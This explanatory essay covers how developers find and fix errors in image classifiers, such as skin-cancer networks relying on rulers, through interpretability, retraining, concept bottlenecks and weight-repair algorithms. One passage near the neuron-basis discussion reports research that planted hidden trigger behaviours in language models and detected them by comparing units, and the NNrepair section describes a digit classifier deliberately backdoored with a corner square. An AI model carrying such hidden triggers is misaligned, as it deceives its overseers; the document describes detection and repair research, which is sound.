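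This audit is convincing because the generator produced the changes without anyone having to guess the shortcut, and dermatologists judged whether each change made medical sense. But a generator can alter several things at once. If dark lesions in its training images tend to have pinker skin around them, it may make the skin pinker whenever it darkens the lesion, even if the classifier ignores the skin's colour. Measuring the effect of a single cue requires changing it alone, as Winkler's team did with ink. The audit's findings are also limited to changes the dermatologists could see and describe.

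### Searching a network by description

SemanticLens makes a searchable index of a network's parts, whereas all the tools so far treat the network largely as a source of scores and responses. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. They first collect the images that make each unit respond most strongly. A separate model, trained to match images with text, turns each collection into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The model can do the same for a phrase, so a developer who types "ruler" gets the units whose lists are closest to the list for that word.

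The team applied this to a melanoma classifier and compared its units with the ABCDE checklist, the version of the rule that includes change over time. Some units matched signs a dermatologist would accept, but others responded to artefacts such as rulers and plasters. The comparison takes little human effort, because nobody has to look through thousands of units one by one, and it produces a list of specific parts to investigate.

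The index depends heavily on the second model. If that model can't distinguish an irregular streak from a hair, it will list the unit under the wrong heading. The images that activate a unit most strongly may also misrepresent how it behaves on ordinary ones. A unit's response to rulers doesn't prove that rulers affect the diagnosis, since Rane's network responded to the pasted lens in its early layers and filtered it out later. To test for an effect, the developer has to change the unit or the ruler and see whether the score changes.

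### Ten units that detect curves

The most detailed attempt to understand part of an image classifier, *Curve Detectors* by Cammarata and colleagues, concerns the simple task of detecting curves. It examines ten units in a middle layer of InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which won the 2014 ImageNet competition. Each unit appeared to respond to curves of one orientation, and together they covered nearly all orientations. The network was trained only to name the object in a photograph, not to find curves.

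The researchers generated images that excite each unit as much as possible. These images always showed curves, even when the team adjusted the procedure to produce more variety. Many of the real photographs that excited one unit most were pictures of clocks, so a quick look might have suggested that it detected clocks. The unit's response, before negative values are set to zero, is a weighted sum of responses in the previous layer. The team could therefore calculate exactly how much each earlier unit had contributed, which showed that the curved edge caused the response.

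Cammarata also sorted more than 800 pictures by hand without seeing how strongly that unit had responded. Strong responses came almost entirely from pictures he had labelled as curves. Weak responses were far more common, and their sources were less clear. When the team weighted each response by its strength and frequency, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. The team attributes the other 45% to noise and to faint curves that Cammarata had missed. Some of the pictures did contain faint curves, but 45% is a large share to attribute to these two causes.

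Computer-drawn curves gave a cleaner test than photographs because the team could vary orientation, radius, colour and brightness separately. These curves produced responses up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Colour and brightness made little difference, but barely visible changes in orientation or radius could shift the response by several standard deviations. A part of a network can have a clear function and still perform it erratically, and a developer who knew only the name "curve detector" would miss this source of error.

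### Writing the weights by hand

A stricter test of understanding a mechanism is to rebuild it. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues did this in *Curve Circuits* (2021). They read the network's weights to work out how it combines small edges into lines and lines into curves. Then they wrote a short program that sets the weights for hundreds of units across five layers, using the same plan without copying the trained values.

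The hand-written units, which were not trained, responded to drawn curves of many radii and orientations much as the trained ones did. They worked less well on colours and textures, for which the original network has extra components. This kind of test, which is never applied to saliency maps, gives strong evidence that the researchers understood the core of the mechanism, because a false account would be unlikely to produce a working copy.

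It also shows that people can write a small part of an image classifier themselves, after learning how from a trained one. But a curve is much simpler than a melanoma, and understanding ten units that detect curves took two long papers.

The same line of research found at least one direct link between a unit and an error. Deleting a unit that detects a head and neck facing right caused the network to misclassify animals that faced right. Someone who saw that error without knowing about the deletion could have looked for the unit responsible, provided it was clear what that unit detected.

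### Are most units readable?

Whether this approach can work for whole networks depends on how many units have a clear function. The older view was that few do. In a study of a small language model, Anthropic (2023) argued that single units are therefore not a natural starting point for human understanding. It cited as an example the InceptionV1 unit that responds to both cats and cars.

On this view, each concept is a pattern across several units. To recover the concepts, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's responses as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers who applied this method to the early layers of InceptionV1 found that some units that had seemed meaningless contributed to readable features. But sparse autoencoders can also find features that look readable in networks with random weights,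 so finding such features isn't enough to show that the network learned them.

Cammarata now argues that this detour is mostly unnecessary. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay, he thinks the cat-and-car unit responds to a V shape that both pictures contain. If so, the unit always responded to one feature, and researchers had described it wrongly. Researchers could easily test this by showing the unit drawings of V shapes, as the team once did with curves.

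Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them readable at every size. A small network might have one unit for all cars where a large one had separate units for different kinds. This is evidence against the idea that networks mix unrelated concepts when they run short of space, because the small ones would then have been the hardest to read. However, he judged the readability himself, and the networks classified everyday photographs. Skin lesions have fewer features that people can name, so the same design might be harder to read after training on them.

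The rest of the evidence comes from language models, and it is unclear how much of it applies to images. In an audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each unit's positive and negative responses separately and estimated that about 90% had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. The estimate depends on how many weak responses the auditor includes and on what counts as one job. Earlier studies reported far lower figures. In one from 2023, about 1.7% of units were interpretable even by a generous measure.

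Part of the disagreement is over whether to define a unit's job by what activates it or by what it adds to the output. Shone and Dunlap describe a unit that became active both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. The two subjects are unrelated, but the unit had a single effect on the output, which was to make the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap also found that the units involved in recalling a fact usually represented something related to it, so a fact could be spread over many units and still be traceable.

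Other work on language models supports the move back to single units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a description based on units needs no more active parts than one based on a sparse autoencoder. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that units are sparse, easy to describe briefly, and predictable.

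How sparse the units are is in dispute. inneratom-ai notes that the companion paper's sparsity figures come from a single model, which sends each word fragment to a few of its many specialised blocks. Keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 units in the chosen blocks (7.8%) raised the model's loss by just 2.9%, but that percentage leaves out a block that is always active. With that block included, the share was about 18%, or 12% when inneratom-ai ranked all the units together. The units may still be readable at 12% or 18%, but explaining a single output would involve more of them.

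Several researchers think Cammarata's essay changes little. In the news report, Chris Potts of Stanford regards it as not much more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds it interesting but not a significant update to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Cammarata accepts that his findings are not a full solution and that it is still unclear how important combinations of units are. That question matters most for debugging, as the ruler network illustrates.

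The most practical test so far compares a network before and after a change. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied language models fine-tuned to have hidden behaviours, such as reacting to a secret trigger. Comparing each unit with its counterpart in the original model helped an auditor find the behaviour. Skin classifiers are often fine-tuned from an ImageNet network, so a developer could make the same comparison to see which units had changed to respond to rulers or ink. Researchers had planted the hidden behaviours in these tests, as Ribeiro's team had planted the snow.

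## How do developers correct a classifier in practice?

A developer who has traced a classifier's errors to rulers, missing patients or wrong labels usually changes the training images or the training procedure and retrains the network, rather than editing the weights. Retraining often reduces total errors, but it also causes new ones. Developers therefore write ordinary code around the network to catch some of the remaining errors. They can also build a classifier so that a doctor can correct its intermediate findings for each patient.

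### Changing the data and retraining

If a classifier fails on cases that its training images lacked, developers collect more images of those cases. *Pre-deployment assessment of an AI model to assist radiologists* describes a classifier that finds small wireless implants in chest X-rays before a patient has an MRI scan. Most of its misidentifications came from poor images, and the next most common cause was a type of implant missing from its training images. In the planned clinical version, radiologists correct a wrong label with a click or mark a new type of implant, and developers use this feedback to retrain the classifier.

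Labels can also go out of date. *Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI* gives the example of heart failure, whose definitions have changed enough that a ten-year-old label may now be wrong. It recommends checking accuracy for each patient subgroup after any such correction.

A team can deal with a shortcut by cropping it out or by collecting new images so that it no longer predicts the label. In the earlier example, rulers appeared beside 100 of 200 melanomas but only 40 of 800 moles. Suppose the team rephotographs 360 of the other moles with a ruler and replaces the old pictures. Half of the melanomas and half of the moles now have rulers, so melanomas make up 20% of the photographs with rulers and 20% of those without. The network can no longer lower its loss by using the ruler alone. Pasting rulers in digitally would be cheaper, but the network might learn to tell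 pasted rulers from real ones.

The developers of one skin-cancer classifier trained it further on images with confirmed diagnoses. Its sensitivity for melanoma rose from 86% in 2020–2021 to 100% in 2022–2023, according to Medicom's *Improved AI tool shows high sensitivity rates in skin cancer detection*. Medical Xpress' *AI software shows significant improvement in skin cancer detection, new study shows* (2023) reports that the newer version also found 189 of 190 skin cancers of all kinds and 541 of 585 precancerous lesions.

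The later test included only 59 melanomas, so the apparent improvement is uncertain. A classifier that misses one melanoma in thirty would still catch all 59 about one time in seven. The two versions also assessed different patients, so the figures can't show whether the new version would miss cancers that the old one caught.

### New errors after an update

Suppose retraining raises a classifier's accuracy on 10,000 test images from 90% to 92%. The table shows one way this could happen.

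| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 8,700 | 300 | 9,000 |
| Old version wrong | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |

The update corrects 500 cases and breaks 300. The same rise in accuracy could come from 200 corrections and no broken cases, or from 1,000 corrections and 800 broken cases. To find out how many cases changed, the team has to run both versions of the classifier on the same images and compare the answers one by one.

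Yan, Xiong and colleagues did this for several kinds of update to ImageNet classifiers in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020). The last column gives broken cases as a share of all test images.

| Update | Error before | Error after | Broken cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same network design, trained again | 30.2% | 30.3% | 6.4% |
| Larger network of a similar design | 30.2% | 25.9% | 4.9% |
| Larger network of a different design | 30.2% | 22.9% | 4.0% |
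| Twice as many training images | 28.6% | 23.7% | 4.0% |
| 1,000 classes instead of 500 | 19.3% | 23.7% | 8.1% |

The larger network of a similar design corrected about 9.3% of the images but introduced new errors on 4.9%, roughly one for every two it fixed. New errors also appeared when both versions started from the same pretrained weights. The team fine-tuned an ImageNet network twice to recognise species, and the second version introduced new errors on 7.8% of the cases. These errors tended to occur on images for which a group of networks' predictions were uncertain, but the predictions were also uncertain for many other images, so a developer couldn't reliably identify the new errors in advance.

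Yan and colleagues reduced the number of broken cases by adding a term to the loss:

loss = usual loss + (1 + 5 × *r*) × distance between the old and new scores

Here *r* is 1 if the old network classified the image correctly and 0 if it didn't. The penalty for departing from the old network is therefore six times as large where the old network was right. For the larger network of a similar design, the penalty cut broken cases from 4.9% to 2.9% but raised the error rate from 25.9% to 26.5%. Averaging the answers of 16 networks reduced broken cases further without raising the error rate, but it takes 16 times as much computation.

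Adding classes, such as rare diagnoses in a hospital's skin classifier, is especially disruptive because a new class can outscore the correct old one. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) add a constant to the new classes' scores during training, so an old class is chosen only if its score exceeds their original scores by more than that constant. They then remove the constant, which leaves the old classes with a margin. Combined with penalties for departing from earlier networks' correct answers, this reduced broken cases on ImageNet from 9.2% to 6.1% with no loss of overall accuracy.

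These rates are for everyday objects and species, and a skin classifier's rates could be higher or lower. *Bringing AI to the clinic* recommends that hospitals keep old versions of their software so that a radiologist comparing this year's scan with last year's can run the same version on both. Otherwise, the radiologist could mistake a change in the network for a change in the disease.

### Protecting rare groups

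Ordinary training can produce a classifier that does poorly on a small group of images, such as lesions on dark skin. To study this, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting birds cut from photographs onto backgrounds of land or water. The classifier must label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird, and the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images.

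The table shows the four groups of training images, with invented losses for a network that relies on the background and one that relies on the bird.

| Group | Images | Loss using background | Loss using bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average over all images | | 0.18 | 0.30 |
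| Largest group loss | | 2.0 | 0.3 |

Ordinary training would favour the network that relies on the background, because its average loss is lower. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises a different quantity:

group DRO loss = largest of the groups' average losses

By this measure, the network that relies on the bird is much better. During training, the procedure gives each group a priority, raises it for groups with high losses, and scales each image's effect on the weights by its group's priority.

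Group DRO didn't work well with standard training settings. A large network can memorise all 4,795 training images, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so there is no worst group left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues had to prevent memorisation by penalising large weights or stopping training early.

With these changes, accuracy on the worst group of test images rose from 63.7% to 91.4%, while average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%. A simpler method, showing the network all four groups equally often, achieved most of the gain, with 88.0% on the worst group and 95.1% on average. Both methods require a label for the background of every training image, so someone must already know about the shortcut.

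### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the right features. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on Waterbirds and then tested it on birds against a plain grey background. Its worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 73.8% on the usual backgrounds. The network could recognise the birds well, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

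Kirichenko and colleagues therefore replace only the last layer of the network. They train the new layer on a small set of images in which all four groups are equally common, with a penalty that favors using only a few of the features. A network like Stanford's would still produce the same 2,048 numbers, but the new layer would learn a different weighted sum of them. Retraining the last layer takes only minutes on one graphics processor, even for a collection the size of ImageNet.

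| Waterbirds | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues | 63.7% | 97.0% |
| Group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Ordinary training, Kirichenko and colleagues | 74.9% | 98.1% |
| New last layer, Kirichenko and colleagues | 92.9% | 94.2% |

The method depends on the earlier layers having learned the right features. They usually had learned them, except when the shortcut predicted the label perfectly in training and the true feature was much harder to learn.

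Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried last-layer retraining on images of skin lesions. In their collection, coloured patches appeared beside nearly half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. The researchers pasted patches onto some malignant images to create the missing group, then retrained the last layer on a balanced set of at most 240 images.

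| Group | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, with patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |

The classifier now catches many more cancers, but much of this gain may have little to do with patches. On images without patches, sensitivity rose by 21 points and specificity fell by 17. Lowering the threshold for calling an image malignant would have a similar effect. The balanced set also removed a class imbalance in the original training set, which had more than seven benign images for each malignant one.

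Accuracy on malignant lesions is also still 13 points higher with a patch than without, possibly because the network has learned to recognise the pasted patches. Le and colleagues found another possible reason in the units that feed the last layer. Some of these units responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. A new last layer can use or ignore such a unit, but it can't separate the unit's response to lesions from its response to patches.

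### Finding and removing shortcuts in medical images

In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) combine finding shortcuts with removing them. They first look for groups of images that a network classifies in an unusual way, or for units that behave unlike the others, and ask people to judge what these have in common. In networks trained on a large public collection of dermoscopic images, they found that rulers pushed predictions towards melanoma and plasters pushed them towards harmless moles. Some units responded to a bluish tint.

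The team then represents the shortcut as a direction in the network's responses, as TCAV does, and ranks all the images by how far the network's response to each one points in that direction. When the shortcut was a ruler, this ranking almost perfectly separated images with rulers from those without, and it turned up rulers that earlier labelling had missed. A developer can therefore start with a few examples and find most of the others without looking through the whole collection.

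To test the removal step, the researchers added a black circle, like the view through a microscope, to some melanoma images in the training set. They then compared accuracy on ordinary test images with accuracy when every test image had the circle. They tested two older convolutional designs (VGG16 and ResNet-50) and a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a set of patches. Each cell gives accuracy without the circle, then with it.

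| Repair | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% / 25% | 87% / 28% | 81% / 27% |
| Fine-tune with a penalty for using the circle's pixels | 82% / 73% | 84% / 51% | 77% / 59% |
| Fine-tune with a penalty for using the circle's direction | 82% / 64% | 86% / 76% | 81% / 31% |
| Remove the direction from the responses, without training | 42% / 58% | 82% / 59% | 81% / 30% |
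| Remove it only when the circle seems to be present | 84% / 59% | 87% / 60% | 81% / 30% |

No repair worked best on all three networks. Penalising the direction nearly solved the problem in ResNet-50 but hardly helped the vision transformer. Removing the direction from VGG16 halved its accuracy on ordinary images, probably because the direction overlaps with features the network needs. Pahde and colleagues call this "collateral damage". Limiting the removal to images that seem to contain the circle avoided nearly all of this damage.

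A planted circle is also easier to correct than most real shortcuts, because the researchers knew exactly where it was and which images had it. Marking pixels doesn't work for a colour shift across the whole picture.

### Code around the network

Developers can also prevent some errors without retraining, by adding rules before and after the network. A simple version for a skin classifier might look like this:

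```
1  if the photograph is blurred:           ask for another
2  if the lesion is at an excluded site:   refer to a dermatologist
3  score = network(photograph)
4  if score > 0.30:                        report "suspicious"
5  otherwise if score > 0.10:              refer to a dermatologist
6  otherwise:                              report "benign"
```

A programmer can read, test and correct every line here, but the network in line 3 is as hard to debug as before. DERM, the classifier in the English hospital study, has similar rules. *Digital technologies for the detection of melanoma*, a document from NICE, which assesses treatments for the NHS, reports that DERM is not for use on certain parts of the body and that a fixed order of risk determines the result when a lesion has features of more than one type.

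Developers need to maintain thresholds because the scores can shift. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* simulated a software update that made a scanner's images sharper. The balance between sensitivity and specificity changed suddenly, though neither the network nor the patients had changed. Automatically realigning the scores restored the balance. This kind of correction helps only if the network still ranks patients well, which the network that Winkler's team tested did not do with the worst scale bar.

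Referring uncertain cases to a person, as in line 5, catches only errors with intermediate scores. Ricci and colleagues note that a shortcut can make a network give a wrong answer with high confidence. For example, line 6 would classify a melanoma with a score of 0.02 as benign.

The safest rule is to have a doctor check every result. In the study that Medicom describes, a dermatologist reviewed the benign results and a hospital consultant reviewed the suspected cancers. This protects patients from errors that no threshold would catch, but it saves doctors less time.

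### The label that Google blocked

Code can also stop a classifier from ever reporting a certain class. Google did this in 2015, soon after releasing its Photos app, which labels the people, places and things in users' pictures. A software developer, Jacky Alciné, discovered that the app had labelled photos of Alciné and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google stopped the app from labelling anything as a gorilla and promised to fix the problem, as Grant and Hill (2023) recount in *Where have the gorillas gone?*

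Eight years later, the New York Times tested the app with 44 images of people, animals and objects. It found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023). Searches for baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans and monkeys also failed, although some of the images showed primates. Apple's app couldn't find primates either. Microsoft's OneDrive identified no animals, and Amazon's app used labels that were too broad, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 587*.

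The block was a sensible emergency measure that prevented the app from repeating the insult. But it removed the label without fixing the recognition error, so the app missed every gorilla. Google has since added search based on its Gemini models, so the 2023 results may no longer describe the app. A skin classifier couldn't use the same fix for false alarms, because blocking the label "melanoma" would make it useless.

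### Classifiers that a doctor can correct

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named findings, called concepts, and then uses only those to choose a class. For example, a network could estimate the four counts in the ABCD rule, and the eight-line program could use them to compute the score and choose the class. Suppose the network estimates every count correctly for the tutorial's melanoma except asymmetry, which it puts at zero axes. The score is 0 + 0.3 + 2.0 + 2.0 = 4.3, and the program reports "benign". A doctor who sees the mistake changes the count to two, which raises the score to 6.9, and the program reports "malignant".

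This correction helps one patient and doesn't change any weights, so it can't cause errors in other cases. But a doctor has to notice the mistake, and developers need training images with labels for every finding as well as the diagnosis.

The loss of accuracy varies with the task. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tested the approach on knee X-rays and photographs of birds. On the X-rays, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network, and one version matched that network with about a quarter of the training images. On the birds, ordinary networks made fewer errors, as did versions that gave the final answer priority over the findings. A short list of findings may also omit something that a network could use, such as the overall impression that Stolz and Kunz valued.

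The findings can also carry hidden information, a problem called concept leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that encoded the name of a basketball team in its score for "young" and used the name to predict that a person was male. This is possible because concepts are usually scores between 0 and 1, and small differences in a score can encode other information.

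*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrated leakage with artificial data in which the concepts had no connection to the correct class. The model's accuracy was still high, but it fell to about 50%, the same as guessing, when the researchers forced each concept to be yes or no.

Leakage can turn a doctor's correct answer into a wrong diagnosis. For example, a classifier might score asymmetric moles 0.8 for "asymmetric" and asymmetric melanomas 0.95, and flag any lesion above 0.9 as melanoma. The extra 0.15 reflects some other feature of melanomas that isn't on the list. If a doctor confirms that a harmless mole is asymmetric, its score is set to 1 and the classifier flags it as melanoma.

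Developers can detect some leakage by comparing the model with the best possible use of the true findings. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines it as:

leakage = model's accuracy − best accuracy possible from the true concepts (or 0 if this is negative)

If the true findings allow at most 85% accuracy and the model reaches 91%, the other six points must come from hidden information. Developers can also correct all the concepts and check whether accuracy falls below that of a final step trained on the true concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) finds that such a drop always indicates leakage, but that a model can pass the test and still leak.

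Forcing each finding to be yes or no blocks most of the hidden information. It also discards the network's confidence in each finding, which can lower accuracy when a finding is ambiguous, as many are in early melanomas.

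## Can an algorithm repair the weights directly?

Some software engineering researchers have tried algorithms that look for the few weights behind an error and give them new values, much as a programmer finds and rewrites a faulty line. Ordinary retraining changes nearly all of a network's weights, while adding code around the network leaves them as they are.

These algorithms can correct chosen errors within minutes, and some guarantee the right answer on every image in a list. But their patches often break as many cases as they correct, and most of the algorithms work less well on larger networks. A successful patch also doesn't show that the algorithm found the cause of the error.

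### The repair problem

A repair algorithm starts with a trained network, some failing images, which the network gets wrong, and some passing images, which it gets right. Its task is to:

```
find the smallest change to the weights such that
  every failing image gets the right class, and
  every passing image keeps the right class
```

The two-unit ruler network, whose score is 2 × h1 + h2 − 1, misclassifies the harmless mole with a ruler. The repairs described earlier changed the units, but an algorithm could replace the weight 2 instead. Any value above 0.67 and up to 1.25 corrects this error and keeps the other three images right. The table shows the scores for two such values and adds a harmless mole that was not on the list, with an irregularity of 0.45.

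| Photograph | Weight 2 (original) | Weight 1.25 | Weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mole, no ruler | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Mole with ruler | 0.6 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Melanoma, no ruler | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.4 |
| Melanoma with ruler | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Unlisted mole with ruler | 0.8 | 0.125 | −0.1 |

Setting this weight to 1.25 is the smallest change to it that works, so it solves the problem as stated. But the network still flags the unlisted mole, because a ruler still lowers the irregularity needed for a flag, now from 0.5 to 0.4. A weight of 1 would remove the ruler's effect completely, but the four listed photographs give no reason to choose 1 over 1.25.

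### Ranking the suspects

For ordinary programs, a technique called spectrum-based fault localisation runs many tests and ranks the lines of code. A line is suspicious if failing runs use it more often than passing runs do. A method called DeepFault applies the same idea to networks by counting a unit as used when it is active. One common measure, Tarantula, is:

suspicion = failing share / (failing share + passing share)

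The two shares are the fractions of failing and passing cases in which the unit is active. In the ruler network, h1 is active in the only failing case and in two of the three passing cases, so its suspicion is 1 / (1 + 0.67) = 0.6, while the other unit, h2, scores 0. The measure correctly shows that h1 contributed to the error, but it doesn't show what to change. Deleting h1 made the network miss a melanoma.

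In *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023) rank whole pathways of connected units. They tested the ranking by altering images to activate the suspicious pathways, and reported a fault detection rate of 96.75%, against 89.90% for DeepFault. Such a test can show that a pathway is able to produce errors, but not that it produced the original ones.

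### Arachne: choose a few weights, then search

*Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) describes Arachne, an early method that selects which weights to change and gives them new values. It selects only from the weights that feed the output layer, because changing an earlier layer would probably affect more of the network's answers.

Arachne first measures each weight in two ways on the failing images. One is the gradient of the loss, which training also uses. The other, called the forward impact, is the weight multiplied by the response of the unit that feeds it, which shows how much the weight contributes to the output. Arachne takes the weights with the largest gradients, 20 for each failing image, and keeps those that no other weight exceeds on both measures, usually about five. In the ruler network, it would choose the weight of 2, since h2 is inactive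 in the failing case and its weight scores zero on both measures.

Arachne then looks for new values by particle swarm optimisation. It creates 100 candidate lists of values, drawn at random from a distribution like that of the layer's existing weights. In each round, every candidate moves partly towards the best list it has found so far and partly towards the best that any candidate has found. "Best" means the highest value of:

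fitness = (failing images corrected + 1) / (loss on failing images + 1) + (passing images kept + 1) / (loss on passing images + 1)

The search stops after 100 rounds, or after ten without improvement.

Sohn and colleagues tested Arachne on deliberately undertrained networks. One of them classified images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and its most common error was to label a cat as a dog. They gave Arachne five of these errors and 200 images that the network had classified correctly. The patch reduced cat-to-dog errors by 27.5% on the training images and by 21.3% on the test images. The table shows the patch's full effect on the 10,000 test images, compared with a few more rounds of ordinary training on the same 205 images.

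| | Corrected | Broken | Cats corrected | Dogs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arachne | 106 | 98 | 90 | 51 |
| Further training | 549 | 452 | 200 | 92 |

The patch mostly shifted the boundary between cats and dogs, much as changing a threshold would. It disturbed about 200 images instead of 1,000, but further training corrected more cats and produced a larger net gain, 97 images compared with 8.

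Errors with little in common were harder to repair. Arachne corrected 34% to 49% of the five failing images on average when they were all examples of one of the three most common confusions, but 18% when they were a random selection of errors. In a hand-written program, one wrong line can cause many different failures, as the mistyped 1.3 did for all four asymmetric lesions. Random errors in a network apparently don't share a cause that changing a few weights could fix.

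The side effects of patches also accumulate. The team took a fully trained CIFAR-10 network and used Arachne to try to repair 20 errors one after another. Arachne fixed 15 of them, and accuracy on separate images fell from 72.3% to 70.0%.

### NeuRecover: use the training history

Arachne chooses weights by looking only at failing images, so it can pick weights that passing images also need. Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues (2022), in *NeuRecover*, try to avoid this by comparing the network with a copy saved one pass through the training data earlier. Some images have gone from right to wrong between the two copies, and others from wrong to right. NeuRecover selects weights that meet three conditions:

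- They changed a lot between the two copies.
- They strongly affect the images that went from right to wrong.
- They don't strongly affect the images that went from wrong to right.

A particle swarm then searches for new values, giving more importance to preserving the results on images the network already classifies correctly. The table shows the results for a CIFAR-10 network when the repair again targeted cats mistaken for dogs.

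| | Targeted errors corrected | Right answers broken | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRecover | 4.6% | 0.5% | +0.3 points |
| Arachne | 33.2% | 3.7% | −1.0 points |
| Retraining | 17.3% | 4.9% | +1.2 points |

NeuRecover repairs few cases, but it also breaks few, so it could still be useful where people must investigate every new error. Tokui and colleagues observed that retraining has a "shuffling effect", correcting some images while breaking others in the same class, so a safety team would have to repeat its checks. They recommend retraining when any improvement is welcome and some broken cases are acceptable.

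The method also requires a saved earlier copy of the classifier, which a hospital that bought it is unlikely to have. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) describes a simplified version, NeuRecoverLite, that needs no earlier copy and selects weights that affect failing images but not passing ones.

### NNrepair: solve for the new values

Instead of searching by trial and error, an algorithm can write the requirements as inequalities and let a solver find values that satisfy them. Usman, Gopinath and colleagues (2021) do this in *NNrepair*. For the ruler network, let δ be the unknown change to the weight of 2. The listed photographs then require:

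```
0.8 * (2 + δ) - 1   <= 0    (mole with ruler)
1.2 * (2 + δ) - 0.8 >  0    (melanoma with ruler)
0.2 * (2 + δ) + 0.2 >  0    (melanoma without ruler)
```

The mole without a ruler adds no condition, because h1 is inactive for it. The solver can return any δ greater than −1.33 and at most −0.75.

A middle layer is harder to repair because an image's label gives the right class but not the right response for each unit. NNrepair infers a target from images that the network classifies correctly. For each class, it finds patterns of active and inactive units that occur with correct answers, picks the one shared by the most images, and requires the misclassified images of that class to produce it too. The pattern serves as a kind of substitute specification, but it comes from the network's own behaviour and could repeat the network's mistakes.

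Solving for all classes at once would be too slow, so NNrepair makes a separate repaired network for each class and then combines them. Accuracy on ordinary images rose by only 0.16 points on CIFAR-10, from 81.04%, and by at most 0.20 points on handwritten digits.

NNrepair did much better on one digit classifier that had been deliberately trained to answer "7" whenever a white square appeared in the corner. The repair raised accuracy on such images from 10.4% to 55.9%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary digits by 3.1 points. In a CIFAR-10 network with the same kind of planted shortcut, accuracy on the marked photographs rose only from 15.9% to 19.7%.

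### Repairs with a guarantee

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) describes a method that, unlike the ones above, is guaranteed to correct every failing image in a finite list by changing one chosen layer, if such a repair exists.

The main obstacle is that a weight in an early layer has two effects. It changes how strongly later units respond, and it can also switch them on or off. Each switch makes the output change in a new way, so finding the best repair quickly becomes infeasible. Sotoudeh and Thakur separate the two effects by making two copies of the network. The first copy never changes and decides which units are on. The second copy computes the output, using the first copy's decisions, and the algorithm changes one layer of it. The output then depends on the changes in a simple way:

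new output = old output + sum over weights of (gradient for the weight × change in the weight)

Because this equation is exact for changes of any size, requiring the right class to score highest gives a set of linear inequalities, which standard software can solve efficiently. The software returns the smallest change that satisfies them all, or proves that no change to that layer of the second copy will.

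The team tried this on an ImageNet network reduced to nine classes. The network classified 93.6% of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 18.6% of 752 unusually difficult ones. After the repair, it classified all 752 correctly. With the best choice of layer, the repair took eight and a half minutes and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 points. Fine-tuning the network until it classified all 752 correctly took more than an hour and lowered that accuracy by 13.4 or 15.4 points, depending on the settings.

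The guarantee can also cover infinitely many images. In a second test, the team required a digit classifier to give the same answer for every amount of fog between a clear image and a foggy one. The method divides this line of images into segments on which the output changes at a constant rate, so checking the ends of each segment is enough. After a repair with 100 such lines, accuracy on other foggy digits rose from 19.5% to as much as 65.5%, while accuracy on clear digits fell by 5.9 points. Fine-tuning with well-chosen settings did better on both, reaching 79.5% on foggy digits and losing 3.2 points on clear ones. But it offered no guarantee, and with other settings it sometimes ruined the network.

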